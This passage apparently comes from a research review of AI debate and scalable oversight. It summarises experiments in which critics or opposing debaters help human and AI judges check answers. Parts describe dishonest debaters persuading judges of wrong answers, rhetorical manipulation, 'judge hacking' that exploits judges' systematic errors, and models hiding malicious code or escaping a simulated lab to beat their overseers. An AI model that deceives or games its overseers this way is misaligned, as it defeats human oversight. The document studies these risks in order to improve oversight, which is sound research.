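Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of right or wrong gives the judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can sway a judge that was right. Voting barely helped either. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above Phi-4, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. On one set of common-sense questions, the three best judges scored between 79.3% and 79.6%. Since the judges had the reference answers, some of these shared mistakes could be errors in the automatic labels, though Laddha and colleagues expect such errors in only a small fraction of cases.

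### What the results mean for a weaker judge

Most of these experiments test whether a group of models does better than its members do alone. A critic that helps a weaker judge is instead meant to show the judge something it would have missed. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), for example, reports that cooperative discussions produce more accurate group answers than adversarial ones. But an opponent could make the group's answer worse and still help an outside judge find the errors in it.

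A vote also can't replace an opponent when the models are untrustworthy. Suppose a weak judge consults three copies of a strong model that has learned to give a convincing wrong answer to a certain kind of question. All three will give that answer, and their agreement will make it look more reliable. An opponent rewarded for exposing the error has an incentive to disagree, provided it can find the error.

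Liang and colleagues ran one experiment with a weaker judge. Two GPT-3.5 debaters discussed how to translate ambiguous Chinese sentences, and the judge was either GPT-3.5 or the weaker Vicuna-13b. The figures for GPT-3.5 alone are averages over the three kinds of sentence, weighted by the number of sentences of each kind.

| System | Automatic quality score | Human rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
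| GPT-3.5 alone | 83.6 | 3.42 |
| GPT-3.5 debaters, Vicuna-13b judge | 83.2 | 3.47 |
| GPT-3.5 debaters, GPT-3.5 judge | 84.4 | 3.69 |

With the weaker judge, the debate did about as well as GPT-3.5 alone, so most of the benefit depended on a judge as capable as the debaters. This was one test on one task, and the researchers had not trained the debaters to persuade or the judge to decide.

The results on voting matter for critics in two ways. First, a judge that does better with a critic might be benefiting from the extra computation, so it should also be tested without the critic, voting over several of its own verdicts with the same amount of computation. Second, if a critic misses the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the answer, adding more critics like it or more rounds will not reveal those errors.

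## Do people judge more accurately after a debate?

People find more flaws in a summary when a critic helps them, and they check a prover's solutions more accurately after the prover has trained against a weak verifier. Judging a debate is harder, because people hear an argument for each answer and one of the answers is wrong. To measure whether debate helps, researchers need an answer key and questions that the debaters can answer but the judge can't answer alone.

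Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to get such questions. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees only their arguments and the short passages they quote. Software marks which quotations are genuine, so the judge can rely on the quoted words without trusting either debater.

### Hidden stories

In the first experiments, which hid the story only partly from judges, debate did not help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question, then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story. On the questions whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, about half of the total, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3%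 when workers also saw the writers' quotations, and 71.7% when they saw the quotations and the arguments. The arguments therefore added nothing beyond the quotations. The writers had worked separately, so neither side answered the other. Nearly a quarter of the workers surveyed said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of replies and allowed five minutes per judgement. One question asked what an alien ship that has captured some humans cares about most. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer says that the recipients are bounty hunters, and its defender quoted the ship's worry that its masters would be displeased by damaged passengers. The reply countered with a line in which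 the ship says that its masters only want to question and examine the humans. Overall, judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with arguments and replies, and 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger incentives to abstain when unsure did not change this result.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story completely from the judge, who could question the debaters for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile. The debaters were mostly members of New York University's debate team. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which a single person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. They also repeated both set-ups with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, still using human judges.

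At the end, the judge gave a probability for each answer. The judge's score was log₂ p, where p was the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who is 90% sure loses 0.15 when right and 3.32 when wrong, so a few confident mistakes greatly lower the overall score. A judge who gives each answer 50% at the start and stops there scores −1.

| Set-up | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Judge's average score |
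|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between AI models | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with an AI model | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Only the debates between people scored above −1. They led to more accurate judgments than human consultancy, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers also added the consultancies several months after the debates began, with a somewhat different set of participants.

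Judges often made mistakes for different reasons in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the human consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A more skilled dishonest consultant would make this problem worse. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. A better debater might fix this, though the dishonest debater would presumably improve too, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. In a quarter of the mistaken debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could expose a lie.

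In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at convincing judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for a right one. This is probably why debate gave no advantage over consultancy with AI models, since an opponent adds little when the judge can already tell that the model is defending a wrong answer.

### More persuasive debaters

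Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. People and AI models judged the debates.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

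People did almost as well as readers in an earlier study, who scored 89% on similar questions with access to the text. The AI judge still scored well below the 92.5% it reached when it could read the story.

Khan and colleagues then used AI judges to test the effect of persuasiveness. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. A simple calculation shows how persuasive consultants can reduce accuracy. If the judge believes honest consultants with probability h and dishonest ones with probability d, and each kind appears half the time, the judge's accuracy is (h + 1 − d)/2. If a consultant could persuade the judge of anything, h and d would both be 1, so accuracy would be 50%. In a debate, both sides can use the same skill, and on these questions it helped the honest side more.

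That is good evidence for the central claim of debate, at least where a debater can prove a point with a quotation. But the comparison favors debate a little, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design, which Michael and colleagues describe as a worst case. A real assistant would usually be right more often, so asking it a few questions would be a stronger alternative to debate than consultancy is. Their experiment also had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, the condition in which judges did best in 2022. Consultants quoted more text per round than debaters did, so the amount of evidence can't explain the gain, but the choice of evidence might.

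### A gap in information is not a gap in ability

The judges in these experiments could have answered most of the questions by reading the story, but they lacked the time and access to do so. In a typical debate between people, the judge saw about 3.5% of the text. Once a debater had quoted the decisive sentence, the judge could understand it as well as anyone.

In the hidden-story experiments, as in the experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters could see more than the judge but did not have to reason better. A reader of a difficult proof already has every line, so quoting some of them gives the reader no new information. The opponent would have to break the disputed step into smaller ones that the reader can check, and the hidden-story experiments did not test whether people can use such an explanation.

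The results show that debaters can direct a competent judge to the right evidence. This would help the company whose records run to hundreds of pages, because its expert mainly needs to know which pages to read. The results are much weaker evidence that debate would help with the three-year research plan. Michael and colleagues say they don't know whether their result extends to gaps in reasoning or persuasion.

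The stories were also convenient because judges had no opinion about them. In 91% of the human and AI debates and consultancies that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compares debate with consultancy on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. The researchers selected 121 difficult claims that experts had checked against journal articles, and recruited judges with different prior beliefs.

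*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used technical subjects that few people know well, such as black hole imaging, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. The researchers analysed judgements from 507 people, each of whom saw one debate or consultancy. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers used these answers to balance the groups, so that about half the judges started with a false general belief.

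Participants then chose between two statements that were more specific. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, restricting an existing market, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and given up. After three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose again. A variation tested whether what they had learned carried over by asking them a different question on the same subject after the debate.

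| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

The debate group's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). But the group had started unusually low, and people who were guessing would have moved towards 50% just by guessing again. It is therefore more informative to look at who changed their minds. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one, while only 11% of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. After consultancy the corresponding figures were 41% and 44%, so people were about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a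 wrong one.

It also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy fell slightly. Confidence rose less after a debate, from 58 to 68, and gave some indication of whether people were right. Across the single-judge and human discussion groups, people who rated their confidence at 75 or higher just after reading a debate were right 74% of the time.

The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is weak. Carro and colleagues point out that accuracy after the debate was nearly the same in both versions. But the 58.4% accuracy was not significantly better than chance, and the uncertainty interval for the difference between the versions runs from −15 to +13 percentage points.

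The 57.6% figure is low compared with the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment, perhaps partly because these debaters had no verified quotations. When one said that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976, the other could insist that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use, and the judge had no document to check. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. Still, debate moved the participants in the right direction, even though they had a real disadvantage in knowledge and many started with a false belief. Carro and colleagues report that debate also helped in Rahman and colleagues' study, though the gains there were smaller.

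### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, most of which already knew many of the answers.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

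Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge doesn't have. In the hidden-story experiments, an AI judge starts near 50% and can get the facts only from the debaters, whereas these judges had little to gain. This explains the small improvements but not the losses. A judge that switches from the right answer to the wrong one after reading a debate has been persuaded by the false argument, and Gemma ended up no more accurate than chance.

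To create AI judges with false beliefs, the researchers instructed models to adopt one of the general statements. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 more partisan, raising accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% among copies with the true belief and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% among copies with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more like the human judges, and its overall accuracy improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told each judge both to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate contained good reasons to. A model that stuck to the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

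### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

The most direct evidence against human judges comes from Liu and colleagues, who found, as noted earlier, that rhetorical tricks shift verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. They used four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to keep framing everything around the opening facts, use far more words than necessary, rely on a logical fallacy, or adopt technical and legal jargon. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without reading the story.

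In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. One guest, Fiona, wears pointed heels that leave dents in the thick carpet, and another, a colonel, wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Fiona took the necklace, and the heel marks are the evidence against her. Among participants who explained their verdict on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Several of those 16 reasoned that the colonel's pockets gave him an opportunity. One of them had read a debate in which the argument against the colonel had been padded with extra words.

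The 8.6-point figure is half the gap between two conditions. When the researchers manipulated the first speaker's arguments, 66.9% of judges sided with that speaker, compared with 49.7% when they manipulated the second speaker's. In debates with no manipulation, 70.8% sided with the first speaker, so manipulation appeared to help only the second speaker. That comparison is rough, though, because only 72 people judged unmanipulated debates.

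Several features of the design limit what the result says about debate:

- The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if the change had moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore describe rhetoric selected for its effect, which may be fair for a model trained to win but not for an ordinary debate.
- The estimates for the individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant alone. The experiment can't say which ones work.
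- The opponent's speeches stayed exactly as they were in the original debate. An opponent in a real debate could point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, and the case for debate depends on such replies.
- No group judged the stories without a debate. About half of the participants picked the culprit, which is what guessing would achieve, but the researchers had chosen as the innocent suspect the one whom readers of the original story most often suspected. Debate could have helped, hurt or done nothing.

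Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They treat this as an effect of speaking order. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could equally be because the stories in which it spoke first were easier.

More worryingly, only 30% of people who read a manipulated debate identified the manipulated side. They were less likely to choose that side, but no more likely to find the culprit. High confidence didn't indicate accuracy either, since fewer than half of the most confident judges were right. Carro and colleagues found the reverse. This result suggests that an overseer can't assume a confident verdict is reliable without testing that on the kind of question at hand.

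### When judges share a mistake

A judge who always errs on the same kind of answer does more harm in training than one who errs at random, and an honest opponent may not be able to prevent the harm. Suppose the judge in the ledger debate misreads only the entries written by one clerk, who wrote 1% of them. A liar who knows this puts the false amount among that clerk's entries. The honest opponent finds it and points to it, but the judge misreads it and rules for the liar.

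Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata develop this worry in their June 2026 paper, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right. As Carro and colleagues summarise the paper, judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries may reduce the risk. The rhetorical tricks in the detective stories are a mild form of judge hacking.

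As with the votes among models described earlier, a jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges misreads 10% of entries. If each has trouble with a different clerk's writing, no two misread the same entry, so the majority is always right. If their mistakes overlap only by chance, the majority misreads 2.8% of entries. That is a large improvement against a debater who doesn't know which entries those are, but a debater who can find them still wins every time.

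Carro and colleagues tested human juries in two ways. In the first, they assembled 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had separately judged the same debate, and took the majority's answer. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the second figure to 65.3%, a difference of two groups. Some of the improvement comes from voting itself, because a majority vote amplifies whichever way the members lean, and the debate moved them from mostly wrong to mostly right.

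The groups' votes after the debate still depended on what most members had believed at the start. The vote was right 83.3% of the time where most had started with the true general belief, but only 41.7% of the time (up from 19.4%) where most had started with the false one.

In the second test, groups of people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes. Debate had raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. After the discussion it was 62.2%, but their confidence had risen. People who discussed the debate with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could also be due to chance.

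The experiments with AI juries provide more evidence about diversity because the researchers varied it. During discussion, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% for panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but rose from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven drawn from five different models. Adding more judges without more variety had no effect on accuracy, and requiring the identical judges to reach a consensus made them less accurate.

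Conformity seems to be the cause. In panels of three identical judges, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges assigned the true belief changed their answers more often than those assigned the false one (25.8% against 17.7%), even though they had reported higher confidence. In diverse panels of three, the pattern reversed (18.7% for the true belief against 25.8% for the false one). This reversal could be chance, but it was much clearer in panels of seven.

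These results are consistent with the proposal for diverse juries but don't confirm it. The diverse panels differed in both their assigned personal backgrounds and their underlying models, so either could have made the difference. Carro and colleagues did not test diverse panels that voted without discussion, although the arithmetic above suggests that would be the natural design, and did not vary the diversity of the human groups. Their debaters also argued for fixed statements and had no information about the judges' beliefs, whereas training a model to win would reward it for finding the questions on which most of the jury is wrong.

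## Do weaker AI judges decide more accurately with a critic?

In the hidden-story experiments, debate helped Khan and colleagues' AI judge as much as it helped people, but Carro and colleagues found that it made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. When a judge can read everything, as with a program or a proof, a critic can help only by pointing out something the judge overlooked.

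### Nine tasks in 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended debate with AI judges from one reading task to nine. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth used images, which the judge could also see.

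Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, which again used assigned answers. Debate improved less consistently on judges answering alone. When the article was hidden from the judges, all except the weakest, Gemma 7B, were more accurate with debate than alone, though every judge did better still when it could read the article. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone.

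The researchers also let the model choose which answer to defend. A consultant arguing alone persuaded the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones, so its overall accuracy did not improve.

The judge's own reasoning errors may explain why debate helped so little. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often even though the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument.

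### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a judge does use a critic's objection. A proposer writes a solution to a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution and explains why it agrees or disagrees. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right.

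In the consultancies, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. It never had to argue for an answer it rejected, so this baseline is harder to beat than the usual one. In two shorter versions, the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening message.

The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests check whether a program works, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

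### Scoring verdicts with macro-F1

The proposers were right more often than wrong, so a judge that accepted everything would have looked fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Let a be the number of right answers the judge accepts, r the number of wrong answers it rejects, and e the number of mistaken verdicts of either kind. Then

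F1 for right answers = 2a / (2a + e)

F1 for wrong answers = 2r / (2r + e)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The table works this out for invented verdicts on 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| Invented verdicts | Judge accepts everything | Judge after consultancy | Judge with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 30) | 0 | 12 | 21 |
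| Mistaken verdicts | 30 | 22 | 13 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| F1 for right answers | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

In this example, the critic raises macro-F1 more than accuracy (15 points versus 9) because the judge improves only on wrong answers, which are less common than correct ones.

A researcher who had worked on adversarial debate objected that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly. A judge that guesses at random gets a higher macro-F1 if it accepts about half the answers than if it accepts nearly all, and consultancy makes judges accept more. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the paper, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal respond by using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on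 this measure however many answers it accepts. In the three cases where debate had raised macro-F1, it also raised balanced accuracy by 13 to 14 points and ordinary accuracy by 8 to 11. The gains are therefore real, though they look larger in macro-F1 than in ordinary accuracy.

### Five pairings

In each pairing, a stronger model was both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. The table gives macro-F1 scores. The critics' scores can be calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report.

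| Debater / judge | Task | Judge sees solution only | Critic's own verdicts | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
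| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the top three rows, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7 points with a simpler judge prompt. In the bottom two rows, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, and neither was significant. A true gain of up to about 3 points for gpt-oss and 5 for the smaller Qwen pair could have gone undetected.

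### Better than the judge, not just better than a solver

The protocols assume that checking an answer is easier than producing it. Every critic in this experiment was better at checking than at solving, but this did not predict which judges would decide more accurately with a critic.

Gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.5-122B were both better at checking solutions to programming problems than at solving the problems. Gpt-oss solved 68% of the problems by itself and, as a critic, gave the right verdict on 80% of solutions. Qwen solved 74% and gave the right verdict on 89%. But the gpt-oss judge was already right about 83% of solutions without help, so it was more accurate than its critic. The Qwen judge was right about only 78% without help, so it could gain a lot from its critic.

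Judges gained from debate when the critic scored much higher than a judge that sees only the solution. In the table, this difference is 12 to 20 points for the three pairings that gained, about 1 point for the smaller Qwen pair, and negative for gpt-oss. After debate, the three judges that gained scored about the same as their critics.

Elasky and colleagues tested this further by having a stronger judge, the 122-billion-parameter model itself, decide the larger Qwen pair's debates. They also tried a simpler judge prompt that left out the instructions to distrust the proposer and work through a test independently.

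| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

The debate scores barely change. The gain from adding a critic shrinks because the judge does better without one, as expected if the gain depends on the critic's advantage over the judge.

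The table also shows that about half of the original 14-point gain came from a prompt that made the judge worse at consultancy. The sceptical instructions sometimes led the judge to report bugs that didn't exist. In one case, the proposer and critic both correctly described a program as working. The judge overruled them on the grounds that the program would overwrite the last item of a list when an index was −1, but the line before ruled out that case. However, simplifying the prompt in the same way lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge began to produce verdicts in an unreadable format.

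### Checking an objection or repeating it

A critic that knows more than the judge helps only if the judge examines what the critic says, as two of the programming problems show.

One problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, but the proposer's program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n or above a maximum. Without a critic, the judge ran the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked, and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program would accept this request even though the smallest possible total is 5, so the judge rejected the program.

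In the other, a gpt-oss critic objected that a program failed when its input was 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge dismissed the objection and gave its confidence as 0.99.

To see how common each behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the code or building a counterexample. The table covers correct verdicts.

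| Judge | Checked after consultancy | Checked after debate | Checked after the critic's opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The two judges that gained nothing from the critic checked less when it was present, as if its opinion made checking unnecessary. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In each of the five pairings, these conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough.

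The evidence that judges check answers themselves is also weaker than the evidence for the critic's advantage. No person confirmed Claude's classifications, and a judge can trace a program line by line and still adopt the critic's conclusion. Later figures from Elasky and colleagues also suggest less independent checking. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of answers of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of the drop is explained by the fact that questions that defeat the critic are probably harder. Still, the researchers now think the judges are probably mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view.

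If so, the verdicts are only as trustworthy as the critic. These critics followed prompts and were not rewarded in training for misleading anyone, so the experiment doesn't show how the judges would respond to a critic trying to mislead them.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Most of the improvement over consultancy came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers but only 4 to 7 for right answers. Elasky and colleagues consider the gain on wrong answers more useful for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model a bad method, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

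Opus 4.5's verdicts on the puzzles show what each kind of text adds. The percentages are shares of all answers.

| What the judge saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Consultancy | 27.7% | 2.5% |
| Solution and critic's opening | 19.2% | 0.8% |
| Full debate | 18.5% | 0.8% |

The proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise right answers but also led it to accept more wrong ones. Adding the critic reversed most of that increase. Compared with seeing the solution alone, however, this judge still accepted slightly more wrong answers, so its whole gain came from accepting more right ones. The claim that a critic mainly catches wrong answers therefore holds when the comparison is with the solution and explanation, but not with the solution alone, at least for a judge that starts out too strict.

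### Rebuttals and second opinions

The critic's opening message produced nearly all the benefit. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of questions. Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant difference between one round and three. With the two Claude models, leaving out the later speeches roughly halved the cost per puzzle, from about $1.55 for a full debate to about $0.76 for a single critique and verdict.

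One puzzle shows how a rebuttal can fail. The critic had worked out the correct grid, which matched the proposer's, but misread a 6 in the proposer's ninth row as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its claim without rereading the row.

In theory, longer debates help because each reply narrows the dispute. But one message is often enough to show a programming error, by giving an input on which the program fails, so later speeches may have had nothing left to narrow. The result is therefore weak evidence about arguments that take many steps to refute. It also covers only models that have not been trained on debate, and later speeches may matter more during training.

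To test whether the critic helped only by giving the judge more text from a strong model, the researchers added a second consultant that solved the problem independently and defended its own solution. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance. For the smaller pair, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638. A second consultant did not replace the critic, at least on code. The test does not show whether a judge could do as well by voting over several of its own verdicts.

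### Results that went the other way

Five pairings is a small sample. In an earlier experiment, reported in February 2026, two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 set-ups and better in only one. They used smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini judged by GPT-5-nano. The worst results came when two debaters each wrote a program and both programs were wrong. The judge was right in 11% of these debates, compared with 62% of the consultancies. They attributed this to the judge seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluding that one of them must be right.

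The May paper instead attributes the result to faulty tests in BigCodeBench, the collection that supplied the programming problems. A review of its 1,140 tasks found at least one flaw in 646 of them. One task was to list the dates from a start date to an end date, inclusive. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test was written to accept nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but its decision was scored as wrong because the programs failed the test.

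Faulty tests can't explain all 11 of debate's losses. Eight of the 16 set-ups used grid puzzles with exact answers, so at least three of the losses must have come from those.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems. With the gpt-oss pair, the judge scored 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. They count this as a success because debate beat consultancy, but debate only avoided the harm that consultancy did. The judge would have done just as well without help, and with much less computation. With the larger Qwen pair, debate beat both alternatives. The judge scored 0.690 after debate, 0.535 after consultancy and 0.641 with the solution alone.

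### Is this still debate?

The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also made the more basic objection that a critic that can agree with the proposer is not an opponent, so the set-up is "just a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some help. In the researcher's view, work on scalable oversight needs to test models that are trying to beat each other, because the concern is what happens when a model puts winning ahead of giving the right answer.

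Elasky and colleagues accept that their format isn't adversarial. They chose it so that neither side would have to defend an answer it believed was wrong, which also makes the comparison with consultancy fairer. For training, they propose a reward scheme in which one side gains and the other loses if they disagree. If they agree, neither gains, and both lose if their answer is wrong. They plan to train models on this game and on the traditional one, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

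The objection seems right about how much the results support. They show that a stronger model's honest second opinion can help a weaker judge, but they don't test the central claim of debate, that competition restrains a dishonest model.

Weak judges may even do better when the consultants cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a format in which two consultants work through their disagreement step by step and the judge reviews the outcome. For one pair of consultants, this format did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with stronger ones. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to follow an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. This helps if the consultants are honest, but if both hold the same wrong answer, they have no disagreement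 for the judge to review.

### When the gap in ability widens

A critic has to know more than the judge, but a judge that is too far behind may not be able to check what the critic says. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to get past it, and gave every model an Elo rating, the system used for chess players. If the model being overseen is rated d points above its overseer at that game, the overseer wins with probability

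1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A player has a 50% chance of winning against an equally rated opponent and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers then estimated how a model's skill at each game depends on its general ability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

In debate, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no better at persuading the judge. Both results are good signs for oversight. But in a game about hiding malicious code in programs, extra ability helped the model being overseen more than it helped the overseer.

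Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model with a general rating 400 points higher. They allowed for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 72% of the time both succeed only 52% of the time. With the best number of steps, the estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for the malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory. The chances generally fell further as the gap grew.

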